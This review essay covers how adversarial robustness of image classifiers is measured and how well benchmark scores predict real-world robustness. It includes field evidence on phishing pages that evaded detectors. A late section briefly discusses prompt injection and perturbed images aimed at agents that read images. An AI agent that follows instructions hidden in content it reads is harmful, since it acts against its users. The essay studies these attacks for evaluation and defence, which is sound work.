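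Running five or ten seeds is practical for ResNet-18. Running all 21 methods in the benchmark with one seed each takes about 17 hours in total, so ten seeds would take roughly a week on one processor. Testing can take longer than training. Croce and colleagues needed 11.8 hours to run AutoAttack once on a WideResNet-28-10. A researcher can save time by running PGD-20 on every seed and AutoAttack on a few, but this is risky for methods prone to collapse because a network with almost no robustness can still score about 40% under PGD-20.

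The largest experiments, such as the training of Bartoldson and colleagues' best network, are much harder to repeat. For a gain of several points, one run may be enough to rule out seed noise as the main explanation, provided that the method does not collapse. For smaller gains, researchers can estimate the spread by repeating the comparison on smaller networks, and use a paired test for the large networks. This estimate is only a guide because the spread may change with network size. In Zhong's results for TRADES, the AutoAttack standard deviation was 0.23 points on the smallest network and 0.17 on the largest, but three runs each are too few to tell whether the two differ.

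### What a paper should report

- The clean, PGD-20 and AutoAttack accuracy of every training run, with its seed. For three or five runs this takes only a few lines, and it reveals collapses that an average hides.
- The meaning of any "±" sign: a standard deviation, a standard error or a 95% interval, and whether the training seed, the attack seed or both changed between runs.
- An interval for the difference between the new method and its closest rival, in percentage points.
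- The number of runs that collapsed, out of all runs started. The average of the surviving runs belongs next to this number and should not replace it.
- Baselines trained in the same code, with as many seeds and as many attempts at tuning as the new method. Copied results need a label and their original settings.
- The images used to choose settings and checkpoints, which should not be the test images.
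- A file that records, for each test image and each network, whether the attack succeeded. Other researchers can then make paired comparisons without repeating the attack.
- For a model too expensive to train twice, a plain statement that the result comes from one run, along with repeated runs of a smaller version.

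## Tests on image changes the benchmark leaves out

More seeds and stronger attacks make a robust accuracy more reliable, but the benchmark still measures only whether a classifier keeps its label when each colour value changes by at most eight levels. Rotating a photograph by ten degrees or putting a sticker on an object changes many values by far more, and people still recognise the picture. Experiments are needed to tell whether a high score at $\varepsilon = 8/255$ predicts how well a classifier handles such images, and the answer depends on the kind of change.

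### Larger perturbations

Every perturbation allowed at one $\varepsilon$ is also allowed at a larger one, so true robust accuracy cannot rise as $\varepsilon$ grows. Mądry and colleagues attacked their trained networks at a range of $\varepsilon$ values. Accuracy at values below the one used in training was at least as high as at the training value. On MNIST, accuracy dropped sharply just above the training value.

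*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* recommends plotting such a curve for every defence instead of reporting a single point. Under the basic iterative method, the median change needed to cause failure was 0.030 (7.7 levels) for the network of Mądry and colleagues and 0.037 (9.4 levels) for the TRADES network. The TRADES network, which leads by 8.5 points at $\varepsilon = 8/255$, thus typically withstands changes about a quarter larger.

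TRADES is ahead of the other network at $\varepsilon = 0.05$ (13 levels) but behind it at 0.15 (38 levels), so neither network is more robust at every perturbation size. The larger value is about four times the median, so presumably few images are still classified correctly there, and the reversal matters little for small perturbations.

Rankings also change with what the attacker knows. One defence in the same comparison, random self-ensemble, adds noise inside the network and averages the predictions. Its accuracy was 23.5% under the basic iterative method, which uses full access to the model, compared with 48.3% for the network of Mądry and colleagues. Under NES, an attack that uses only output probabilities, its accuracy was 79.7%, compared with 65.5% for the Mądry network. The noise probably disrupted NES's gradient estimates, since another attack with the same access reduced both networks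 to 48.6%.

### Other ways to measure size

The ℓ2 norm of a perturbation is the square root of the sum of its squared changes, and the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. A limit on either norm allows large changes to a few values. RobustBench's ℓ2 leaderboard uses $\varepsilon = 0.5$ on the scale from 0 to 1. An attacker can change all 3,072 values by about 2.3 levels each, which is well inside the ℓ∞ ball, or change 16 values by 31 levels each, which is far outside it. Since some ℓ2 perturbations fall inside the ℓ∞ ball, this suggests that ℓ∞ training should give some protection against ℓ2 attacks.

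*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* reports that the adversarially trained models were the most robust of the eight CIFAR-10 models it tested, and that their robustness carried over from the ℓ∞ threat model to ℓ2. The tests included ℓ2 attacks that need no gradients, which matters because gradient masking can distort the results of an ℓ2 test even if the ℓ∞ test is sound.

On MNIST, for example, Mądry and colleagues found that their ℓ∞-trained network kept quite good accuracy under ℓ2 attacks as large as 4.5. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, trained a network of the same design and measured 11.3% accuracy at an ℓ2 size of only 2, using gradient-free attacks as well. Its first layer had learned to filter out pixel values below a threshold. Most MNIST pixels are black, so the gradient for them is zero until a change crosses the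 threshold, and PGD can't use it to find the larger changes that would fool the network.

To study ℓ1 changes, Tramèr and Boneh trained the wide residual network of Mądry and colleagues on CIFAR-10 with different attacks. They set the ℓ∞ limit at 4/255, half the usual value, and the ℓ1 limit at 2,000/255, a total change of 2,000 levels across all the colour values. They tested on 1,000 images. In the last column, an image counts as correct only if the network withstands both kinds of attack.

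| Trained against | Under ℓ∞ | Under ℓ1 | Under either |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ℓ∞ | 71.0% | about 19% | 16.4% |
| ℓ1 | 53.4% | 66.2% | 53.1% |
| The stronger of the two, for each image | – | – | 61.1% |

(The 19% follows from the published average of the two accuracies, 44.9%.)

ℓ∞ training helps against ℓ1 attacks, but most of the robustness disappears. Training against ℓ1 carries over to ℓ∞ much better. These gaps are far larger than the sampling error of about 1.5 points, although each row is a single network. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) cautions that Tramèr and Boneh do not mention restarts for these models, so the accuracies might fall further. However, their paper lists 20 restarts for its CIFAR-10 attacks.

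### Why one kind of robustness can exclude another

Tramèr and Boneh also proved that the conflict can be unavoidable, using the example from the debate over clean accuracy with one strong feature and many weak ones. In that example, a small ℓ∞ shift reversed the weak features but not the strong one. An ℓ1 attacker with a total budget of 2 can reverse the strong feature by moving it from +1 to −1, but the same budget barely changes the sum of the weak features, which averages about 111.

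| Classifier | Clean | Under ℓ∞ | Under ℓ1 | Average under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the strong feature | 95% | 95% | 0% | 47.5% |
| Averages the weak features | 97.7% | 2.3% | 97.5% | 49.9% |

Under the theorem, no classifier for this task can average more than 50% over the two attacks, which is no better than always giving the same answer. The conflict is less extreme on real images, where the network trained on both attacks reached 61.1% against either, about five points below the best that the separately trained networks would allow. Tramèr and Boneh also noticed that on most images the networks were robust either to every attack or to none, so some images seem easier to classify robustly whatever the attack.

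### Rotations and shifts

In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) rotated CIFAR-10 images by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to three pixels in each direction. Because only the angle, horizontal shift and vertical shift vary, the team could try every combination of 31 angles and 25 shifts, or 775 per image.

| Training | Clean | Random rotation and shift | Worst shift | Worst rotation | Worst combination |
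|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.62% | 60.93% | 66.17% | 24.71% | 2.80% |
| ℓ∞ adversarial | 80.21% | 58.33% | 59.02% | 20.98% | 6.02% |
| Random rotations and shifts | 90.02% | 90.92% | 79.01% | 76.33% | 58.90% |
| Worst of ten rotations and shifts | 91.34% | 92.35% | 83.01% | 81.82% | 69.17% |

ℓ∞ training did very little here. It raised accuracy under the worst combination by 3.22 points, while training on rotated images raised it by 56 to 66. The ℓ∞ network was worse under shifts alone and rotations alone, but only because it made more mistakes on unaltered images. Of the images it classified correctly to begin with, it kept 74% under the worst shift and 26% under the worst rotation, against 71% and 27% for the standard network.

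Tramèr and Boneh also found that ℓ∞ training helped little on CIFAR-10, raising accuracy under rotations and shifts from 5.9% to about 9%. On MNIST, Engstrom and colleagues found that it lowered accuracy under the worst combination of rotation and shift from 26.02% to 1.20%. These results are some of the clearest evidence on whether ℓ∞ robustness transfers to other image changes, because they come from two independent experiments with exhaustive or near-exhaustive searches. However, both experiments used only a few networks from the early years of adversarial training.

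PGD is a poor test for these changes. Engstrom and colleagues ran a 200-step gradient attack on the three settings, and it left the standard network with 62.69% accuracy. Trying ten random combinations left 20.13%, and the full grid left 2.80%. The loss has many low peaks as the angle and shift vary, and the gradient attack gets stuck on them. The same attack left the ℓ∞ network with 33.24%, which would have made ℓ∞ training look harmful, although it gives a small gain under the full grid.

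An attacker can also combine a rotation and shift with an ℓ∞ perturbation. Tramèr and Boneh trained a network against both kinds of change, and it kept 65.7% accuracy when the attacker chose one kind for each image. Accuracy fell to 56.0% when the attacker could apply smaller versions of both to the same image. Mixing ℓ∞ and ℓ1 perturbations lowered accuracy less, from 61.1% to 58.0%, for the network trained on those two.

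### Patches, colours and unforeseen attacks

A patch attack can change the pixels in a small region of an image by any amount. A 5×5 patch covers 2.4% of a CIFAR-10 image and contains 75 colour values, each of which can change by up to 255 levels. Croce and colleagues list patch attacks among possible future leaderboards, so the current scores do not cover them.

The ℓ∞-trained network's accuracy fell to about 19% under ℓ1 attacks, so strong protection against patches seems unlikely. An ℓ1 budget of 2,000 levels spread over the patch would change its values by 27 levels on average, and a real patch can change them far more. This inference comes from a different attack, so it is weaker evidence than the rotation experiments.

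Colour changes can also fall outside the ℓ∞ ball without changing which object people recognise. For example, adding 20 levels of red to every pixel tints a picture of a frog, but people still see a frog. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) built a set of tests using attacks that were not part of a model's training, including four new attacks. They found that existing defences gave little robustness to these attacks and that ℓ∞ tests alone gave a narrow picture of robustness. Their models classify ImageNet photographs, so the results support a general warning about relying on ℓ∞ tests more than any figure for CIFAR-10.

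### Average-case and worst-case accuracy

Tests of blur, noise or bad weather usually have no attacker. Someone applies a fixed list of changes to every image and averages the results. With $K$ changes $c_1, \dots, c_K$, the average-case accuracy is

$$A_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{nK}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbf{1}\big[f(c_k(x_i)) = y_i\big],$$

while worst-case accuracy, like true robust accuracy, counts an image only if the model labels it correctly after every change.

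If a model misclassifies each image under eight of the 775 combinations of rotation and shift, its average-case accuracy is 99% and its worst-case accuracy is zero. The average estimates how often a camera mounted at a random angle would cause a mistake, while the worst case shows how often someone who can choose the angle would cause one.

Models can rank differently on random and worst-case rotations and shifts. In the experiment by Engstrom and colleagues, the ℓ∞ network was 2.60 points behind the standard one on random changes but 3.22 points ahead on the worst ones. The standard network would be the better choice for handling accidental changes, but neither would be suitable against an attacker.

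Averages can also hide a weakness to one kind of change. A model with 90% accuracy on 14 kinds and 30% on a fifteenth still averages 86%.

### Blur, noise, weather and compression

CIFAR-10-C contains the CIFAR-10 test images altered by 15 types of corruption, including blur, noise, weather effects and compression, each at five levels of severity. RobustBench averages accuracy over all 75 combinations. Many of the corruptions are plainly visible and change pixel values by more than 8/255, so a high ℓ∞ score does not guarantee high accuracy on these images.

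Croce and colleagues measured the accuracy of the models in their collection on CIFAR-10-C, without adversarial attacks. Robust models tended to do significantly better than a network with standard training, and models trained against ℓ2 perturbations improved the most. The ℓ∞ models were noticeably less accurate than the standard network on clean images, so clean accuracy cannot explain their advantage on CIFAR-10-C.

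This is fairly good evidence, from many separately trained models, that ℓ∞ training helps against corruptions on average. But the models' architectures and training data also varied, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of adversarial training. The corruptions are also artificial, and Croce and colleagues warn that real ones may differ.

### New test images

Other tests replace the CIFAR-10 images with different images of the same ten classes. CIFAR-10.1 is a newly collected test set, and CINIC-10 takes its images from another source. Croce and colleagues found that models with higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 also tended to have higher ordinary accuracy on both.

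This correlation is weaker evidence for robust training than the CIFAR-10-C result, because those of these models with higher robust accuracy often had higher clean accuracy too. *CNS-Bench* (2025), a study of ordinary classifiers under gradually increasing image changes, shows how clean accuracy can distort such a correlation. Larger models did better on the changed images, but after removing the effect of accuracy on unchanged images, the correlation with size became negative, at −0.358 for one family of vision transformers.

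The calculation behind this is a partial correlation. If $r_{RS}$ is the correlation between robust accuracy and accuracy on the new images, and $C$ stands for clean accuracy, then

$$r_{RS\cdot C} = \frac{r_{RS} - r_{RC}\,r_{SC}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{RC}^2)(1-r_{SC}^2)}}.$$

Suppose $r_{RS}$ and $r_{RC}$ are both 0.80 and $r_{SC}$ is 0.95. The partial correlation between $R$ and $S$, controlling for $C$, is then only 0.21, so most of robust accuracy's apparent predictive value would come from its correlation with clean accuracy. The same calculation for the RobustBench models would show how much robustness itself contributes.

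### How well the benchmark score predicts robustness elsewhere

Croce and colleagues also attacked the models on the new and corrupted images, using the same $\varepsilon$ as on CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy on these images correlated clearly with robust accuracy on the original test set.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) repeated this kind of test on a much larger scale in *OODRobustBench*, assessing 706 robust models for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet under 23 changes to the source or condition of the images and six kinds of attack that the models had not been trained on. Li and colleagues note that the earlier analysis covered three changes and 39 models, all ResNets or WideResNets. Their collection included more varied architectures and training methods, and they found an almost perfect linear trend between robustness on the original images and on the changed ones.

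They also found that robustness generalises poorly to changed images. The two findings are compatible because benchmark scores can correlate with scores on changed images even when every model scores lower on the changed images. Suppose each model's robust accuracy on changed images is five points less than 0.8 times its benchmark score. Models that score 50% and 70% on the benchmark would then score 35% and 51% on the changed images. The correlation would be perfect, even though the models lose 15 and 19 points.

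A strong trend is also less useful for comparing models with similar scores than it seems. If benchmark scores have a standard deviation of eight points and single models typically deviate from the trend line by 1.5 points, the correlation is still 0.97. A model 0.5 points ahead on the benchmark would be expected to lead by 0.4 points on the new images, much less than the typical deviation. The benchmark can therefore separate weak models from strong ones under changed conditions, but it cannot show which of two models is better when the gap between them is as small as those many papers report.

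### Images outside the ten classes

Some inputs have no correct label among the ten classes. A classifier must still return one of the ten, but a system that uses the classifier might reject images for which the classifier's highest probability is low. Croce and colleagues tested this on images from CIFAR-100, photographs of house numbers and pictures of textures.

Many ℓ∞-trained models were worse than standard networks at separating these images from CIFAR-10 images. Models trained against ℓ2 perturbations were about as good as standard ones. One model trained specifically for the task did even better, so adversarial training need not make models worse at it.

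The ℓ∞ models also assigned probabilities to their predictions that were too low. If a model is right on 85% of images but assigns its predictions an average probability of 64%, it is underconfident by 21 points. The average calibration error, which measures such gaps, was 21% for the ℓ∞ models and 4% for the standard network. Rescaling the logits removes much, but not all, of this difference without changing any predicted label.

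### Larger images

Adversarial training also works on larger images. In the ImageNet tests of *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, an adversarially trained network that also filters noise from its internal signals was the most robust of eight models under white-box attacks. RobustBench uses a limit of 4/255 for ImageNet, which is half its limit for CIFAR-10. One adversarially trained ResNet-18 in RobustBench has an ImageNet accuracy of 52.92% on clean images and 25.31% under AutoAttack.

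Robustness to one kind of attack seems to transfer no better to other kinds on large images. Tramèr and Boneh cite a study by Kang and colleagues in which ImageNet models trained against attacks in one of the ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms were not robust to attacks in the others.

Results on other image changes made without an attacker are less favourable than those on CIFAR-10-C. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) tested ImageNet models against attacks and on four datasets of real-world changes and three of synthetic ones. Among models with the same architecture, those more robust to attacks were less robust to these changes. The gain on CIFAR-10-C may therefore depend on its small images or its particular corruptions.

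Bunzel found that robust models' loss of clean accuracy is especially large on harder datasets such as CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes.

### When keeping the label is the mistake

All of these tests penalise a model for changing its answer when the true class stays the same. A model can also fail by keeping its answer when an image has been altered enough to change its true class. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) call images that cause this failure invariance adversarial examples in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*.

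The attack used 100 MNIST test images of handwritten digits. For each one, an algorithm searched for a close image of another digit, after small rotations and shifts to align the two, and moved the original towards it within the permitted $\varepsilon$. Some other examples were made by hand. An attack succeeded if about 70% or more of the people who labelled the result agreed on a new digit.

| Limit on each pixel | Automated attack | Made by hand |
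|---|---|---|
| $\varepsilon = 0.3$ | 21% | 26% |
| $\varepsilon = 0.4$ | 37% | 88% |

A model with 87% certified accuracy at $\varepsilon = 0.4$ agreed with people on 60% of the automated examples and 12% of the handmade ones, which is about chance. The certificates correctly guaranteed that the model's answer would not change, but that answer was wrong wherever the digit had become a different one.

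The problem comes from using one distance for all images. Let $\varepsilon^*$ be the smallest change that turns an image into another class. A model trained with a limit below $\varepsilon^*$ may still fail on larger changes that leave the class intact, such as a uniform change in brightness, while a model trained with a limit above $\varepsilon^*$ learns to ignore some changes that alter the class. A distance that always placed images of the same class closer than images of other classes would avoid this choice, but Tramèr and colleagues proved that finding one is as hard as solving the classification task.

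ℓ∞ training makes excessive invariance worse, and models that were more robust in the usual sense disagreed with people more often. The evidence is strong for MNIST, where even networks trained for limits below 0.1 were more vulnerable than undefended ones. It is only suggestive for CIFAR-10, where the limit of 8/255 is about a thirteenth of the largest limit in the digit experiments. Even so, people can no longer see the original class in some attacked CIFAR-10 images. Tramèr and colleagues expect the same trade-off on other tasks once models become robust enough. Raising $\varepsilon$ to cover more kinds of change would make the trade-off appear sooner, because models would then score higher for keeping labels that no longer fit.

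## What attacks on deployed systems show

The experiments described so far apply a chosen type of image change and measure how many images a model still classifies correctly. People who attack deployed systems have little in common with the benchmark's attacker, because they want something, such as a stranger's password or free advertising, and will use whatever change gets it most easily.

| | Benchmark attacker | Typical attacker on a deployed system |
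|---|---|---|
| Access | Weights and gradients | Outputs only, or nothing |
| Attempts | As many as computing time allows | Often few or none, sometimes unlimited |
| Permitted change | Eight levels per colour value | Anything that still serves the purpose |
| Starting point | A given test image | Any image, including one made from scratch |
| Success | Any wrong label | Money, data or a message that gets through |

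### Few attackers need an invisible change

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argued that research on small perturbations had lost touch with the security concerns it cited. They counted well over fifty papers with essentially the same rules, in which the attacker receives a random image and may change it only within a small ℓp ball. To see who might face such a limit in practice, they sorted attackers by what they can submit:

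- **Indistinguishable perturbation:** a given image, changed so slightly that nobody can tell.
- **Content-preserving perturbation:** a given image with any change that keeps its content, such as the person it shows.
- **Non-suspicious input:** anything that looks genuine to a person.
- **Content-constrained input:** anything that carries a certain payload, such as an advertisement or working malware.
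- **Unconstrained input:** anything at all.

In one scenario from Gilmer and colleagues, a pirate streams a pay-per-view boxing match to people who haven't paid. An automated system compares streams with the copyrighted broadcast and shuts down any that match. The pirate must alter the video enough to avoid a match while keeping the fight enjoyable to watch. Viewers want the pirate to succeed, so they will put up with a cropped picture, a wide border or a recording of a television screen. Gilmer and colleagues report that pirates already use such tricks. The benchmark's threat model does not cover this attack, because cropping and rescaling a picture can change many colour values by far more than eight levels.

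Gilmer and colleagues found no compelling example of an attacker who needs a change to be indistinguishable. A less visible change can help an attacker, for instance by delaying discovery, but a visible one may still succeed. The ℓp limit also measures visibility poorly. Shifting a picture by one pixel is hard to notice, but for most images it is a large perturbation in any ℓp norm.

An attacker who can choose the image may not need to change it. They can submit ordinary images until the model gets one wrong, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack. The main network of Mądry and colleagues misclassifies 12.7% of unaltered test images, compared with 4.8% for the same architecture after ordinary training. Adversarial training therefore makes this attack easier, reducing the average number of attempts needed from about 21 to about eight.

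Ian Goodfellow, who helped introduce the ℓ∞ test and co-wrote the critique, took a different view in a separate passage of the same paper. He argued that security depends less on how many errors a model makes than on whether attackers can find them easily, repeat them and reuse them on other models. He recommended choosing between models by estimating how often an attacker will be present. If the ordinary network scores zero under attack, Mądry and colleagues' robust network has the higher overall accuracy once attackers supply more than about 15% of the images. In a published comparison of other networks that the paper reproduces, the threshold was 7.1%. Both figures assume that attackers use small perturbations, so they would not help in choosing a model to use against attackers such as the pirate in the boxing example.

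### Road signs and glasses

Researchers have also fooled image-reading models with physical objects. These cases are demonstrations, and they do not show that criminals use the same methods.

In one study, Evtimov and colleagues altered stop signs to make a model misread them. Gilmer and colleagues point out that the changes were easy to see and took effort and expertise. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down, which works in any light and from any angle. Wind also knocks signs over, so designers of self-driving cars have to plan for missing signs whether or not anyone attacks the classifier.

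Sharif and colleagues used specially made glasses to impersonate someone to a face-recognition system. Gilmer and colleagues argue that if a guard also watches the entrance, an intruder would prefer a good prosthetic disguise that fools both the guard and the system. Their objection doesn't apply where nobody is watching. For example, a thief with a stolen phone can hold anything up to its camera, and researchers have demonstrated attacks on the iPhone X's face unlock.

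The demonstrations show that an attack can work through a camera, even when the attacker controls only an object and not individual pixel values. The cost argument against such attacks is plausible but untested, and Gilmer and colleagues call their scenarios sketches. The altered signs and the glasses both exceed the benchmark's limit of eight levels of change per pixel value, so they are weak evidence that the benchmark is realistic, even if criminals do adopt them.

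### Phishing pages that evaded a detector

Phishing offers better field evidence, because criminals produce many fake login pages and security companies keep records of them. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, and found no incidents that involved adversarial examples or gradient computations. They then obtained data from a security company that uses deep learning to detect phishing pages.

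In July 2022 alone, the detector could not confidently classify about 9,000 phishing pages, which experts had to sort by hand. The vast majority were unlike anything in its training data. Apruzzese and colleagues examined a small subset of the others and found evasion techniques known for decades. According to a later summary in *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the phishers had restyled company names and stretched logos. The project page for *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* has screenshots of 100 evasive pages, so other researchers can check this reading.

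The way such detectors select pages for human review limits what the sample can show. Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023), in *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, describe a commercial detector that compares each page's appearance with the websites of well-known brands:

1. If the page is identical to a brand's known site, the detector treats it as legitimate.
2. If it is highly confident that the page imitates a brand, it marks the page as phishing.
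3. If its confidence is low, it treats the page as harmless.
4. If its confidence is in between, it sends the page to a queue for analysts.

A successful gradient attack would aim for low confidence, so the page would go to users without reaching an analyst. The 9,000 pages came from the uncertain range, so the sample probably misses the attacks that worked best. Even within that range, finding no gradient attacks in 100 randomly chosen pages would only put a 95% upper limit of about 3% on their share. Apruzzese and colleagues are more cautious on their slides than in their title. When they discuss whether real attackers compute gradients, they write, "We cannot prove it (yet)".

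There is stronger evidence that visible changes are enough. Draganovic and colleagues showed phishing pages from the analysts' queue to 126 people without telling them the study was about phishing. Most pages in the queue were poorly made, but some of the better ones deceived nearly all participants, including IT experts. Victims usually have no original page to compare with the fake, so a stretched logo may not make them suspicious.

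Ji and colleagues found similar tricks in a much larger collection of 451,514 phishing pages from July 2021 to July 2023. They tested seven published detection models on these pages and examined 6,000 failures by hand. Some pages had no logo or login form, which the models needed to recognise the brand or the threat. Others had recoloured logos, or a company name in capitals instead of lower case. The phishers may never have encountered these research models, so some failures could be ordinary variation rather than deliberate evasion. The pages also came from a phishing reporting service, so the collection leaves out any that nobody reported.

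In the same study, perturbations computed with full access to a model also undermined logo-based detectors, and these attacks transferred between models. Phishers could therefore benefit from using gradients, but simpler methods may already work well enough.

### Searching without gradients

Attackers can still search systematically without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) models such an attacker as someone who tries random changes and keeps the best. Without a gradient to point to the most promising changes, the attack needs more attempts, so its success depends on how many the system allows.

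In a 2021 contest, participants had to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible, seeing only its outputs. Apruzzese and colleagues report that the winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and that both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The third-placed team was the first to submit a solution and the winners were the last. Query counts therefore leave out the time people spend on an attack.

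Deployed systems can also make it harder to search for an attack that works. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detection as a series of layers that mix machine learning with other methods. The first layers block large-scale attacks, including those that send many queries. Few events reach the deep-learning layer at the bottom, so an attack that fools only that layer may be blocked before reaching it. The system also delays its response, so a spammer can't easily tell which change helped.

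*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes a similar case for systems that detect network intrusions. Outsiders normally can't query them, and network traffic limits which features an attacker can change independently. However, the paper cites Apruzzese's work for the lack of known gradient attacks, so it adds no independent field evidence.

### What access outsiders have

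In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry about whether a third party could send inputs to their AI system, see its outputs or obtain the model itself.

Only 4.1% of participants (about 11 people) reported that outsiders had access to both the model and its inputs, as the benchmark assumes. The share rose to 34.6% when access to the inputs alone was enough. The next table compares the number of queries that participants allowed with the minimum that 11 published black-box attacks needed.

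| Queries open to outsiders | Participants | Attack papers that need this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – |
| No answer | 19.1% | – |

Most of these attacks need between 100 and 1,000 queries, and few companies set a limit in that range. Square Attack, the gradient-free part of AutoAttack, can take 5,000 queries per image. At most 24% of participants reported a limit that would allow that many.

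The survey probably understates the danger in some respects. It covers only third-party access, which leaves out employees, clients and people who steal the weights. Also, 48.1% of participants said they take a model from someone else and train it further on their own data. If the original model is public, an attacker can use its gradients to make adversarial images and try them on the company's version. Such transfer attacks did much less damage than white-box attacks to Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, but a company's model may resemble its public source more closely than separately trained networks resemble each other.

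Grosse and colleagues recruited volunteers through personal contacts, social media and online communities, including one for machine-learning security. The percentages describe these participants and many kinds of AI system, so they are only a rough guide to image classifiers. They measure the opportunity for attacks, not how often attacks happen. Grosse and colleagues cite an earlier study in which practitioners reported evasion attacks, but such reports include only attacks that someone noticed.

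### Models and agents that read images

Small pixel changes may matter more for models that process images together with text, especially in agents, which can click links or send messages in response to an image. A stranger can post an image where an agent will load it. If people will see the image too, the attacker has a reason to make it look ordinary. If the agent uses a model with public weights, the attacker can also compute gradients. An attack under both conditions is closer to the benchmark than phishing or pirated video is.

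The evidence for such attacks comes from the laboratory and does not establish that anyone has used one on a deployed agent. Talluri cites a study of image-reading agents by Wu and colleagues (a different group from the one behind ViT-L/2), which found systematic weaknesses in how the agents connected language to images and used tools when an attacker perturbed their inputs. Talluri also notes that the research in his review includes no field studies of production incidents, so a lack of reported attacks is weak evidence that none occur.

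*Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a critique of security research on language models, discusses prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. Attackers may again have an easier option, since most current attacks use handwritten instructions, and these often work. An attacker can also design an image from scratch, so the attack most closely matches the non-suspicious input in Gilmer and colleagues' list, not the indistinguishable perturbation.

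### The case for the benchmark as a research problem

Rando and colleagues argue that the benchmark can be useful for research even if few attackers follow its rules, because on CIFAR-10 the attacker's goal, the permitted changes and the score all have exact definitions. Researchers can therefore check one another's claims, as Croce and Hein did with AutoAttack, and measure progress from year to year.

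Research on language models lacks these advantages, according to Rando and colleagues. People disagree about which outputs are harmful, and almost any text can be an attack. Attacks written by hand still do better than automated ones, so researchers can't just run a strong standard attack on each new defence.

Rando and colleagues also describe robustness to small perturbations as necessary but not sufficient. Let $S$ be the set of all changes that preserve an image's content. If $S$ includes every perturbation in the ℓ∞ ball $\Delta$, then

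$$A_{\text{true}}(S) \le A_{\text{true}}(\Delta) \le A_{\text{attack}}(\Delta).$$

If changes within the tested perturbation ball preserve an image's content, a model with 44% accuracy under AutoAttack can have at most 44% robust accuracy against all content-preserving changes. A model with 75% could still have close to zero, because its failures may lie outside the ball. A low score is therefore a warning about the model, but it doesn't prove that the whole system is insecure, because an attacker may have no way to find the failures or get them past the system's other layers.

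*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, the 2019 guidelines by Carlini and colleagues, gives another reason for the research, one that would hold even if nobody ever attacked an image classifier. Models that classify ordinary images better than people do can fall to the level of random guessing under attack, so the paper treats robustness as a measure of progress separate from accuracy.

Critics such as Gilmer and colleagues reply that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy intended the ℓp test as a toy problem and hoped its solution would generalise to larger ones. The best solutions by 2018 mostly optimised the test's own metric and did not seem to generalise. For example, the handwritten-digit network of Mądry and colleagues had 0% accuracy when Gilmer and colleagues changed only background pixels, without limiting the size of the change. Drawing a random line across the image fooled it after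 a median of six attempts. The later CIFAR-10 results are more mixed, with some benefit against ℓ2 attacks and image corruptions but very little against rotations.

Rando and colleagues argue that if researchers cannot solve a narrow, formal problem after a decade of work, there is little hope for the broader and vaguer problems of language-model security. This is a reasonable warning but not a proof, because a company can protect a language model by other means, such as filters and monitoring. Rando and colleagues accept that these layers reduce harm, but object that complex and secret defences are hard to test, so nobody outside the company can tell how well they would withstand a determined attacker.

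The two sides agree more than their titles suggest, since both ask researchers to state the purpose of their work. Gilmer and colleagues ask them to describe a realistic attacker or give a reason other than security, while Rando and colleagues ask them to say whether a paper addresses a real vulnerability or a scientific question. A CIFAR-10 result alone can support a scientific claim about training methods, but a security claim also needs evidence about the attackers.

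### What a team can infer about its own system

Suppose a company screens pictures on an online marketplace with a classifier that it trained by a method with a high CIFAR-10 robustness score. The score came from a model with different weights, tested on different pictures, so the company can't expect the same percentage. It can reasonably expect its classifier to resist small perturbations better than one trained in the ordinary way, probably with some loss of accuracy on unaltered pictures. How much this helps depends on how sellers of banned goods try to evade the classifier.

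The team should therefore begin with its own threat model, which states who gains from a wrong label, what they can upload, what response they see and how many attempts they get before losing their account. It should next measure the classifier's accuracy on recent, unaltered pictures from the site. It can then try past evasions, along with new ones from staff who crop, cover or redraw parts of pictures to get banned goods accepted. These attempts should go through the whole system, including account checks and human review, because fooling the classifier may not be enough to get the goods accepted.

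An automated search without gradients, limited to the number of attempts the site allows, would show what a more patient attacker could do. If the classifier began as a public model, the team should also try perturbations computed on that model. A white-box test with AutoAttack shows the worst that small perturbations could do if someone stole the weights. If the classifier has unusual components, that test should also include an attack designed for it.

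None of these tests can measure how many attacks already succeed unnoticed. To estimate that, people have to check a random sample of the pictures the system accepted, including those it accepted with high confidence. If they find no banned goods in 3,000 such pictures, the 95% upper limit on the share of accepted pictures that show banned goods is about 0.1%. On a site that accepts a million pictures a day, that could still be 1,000 pictures a day.
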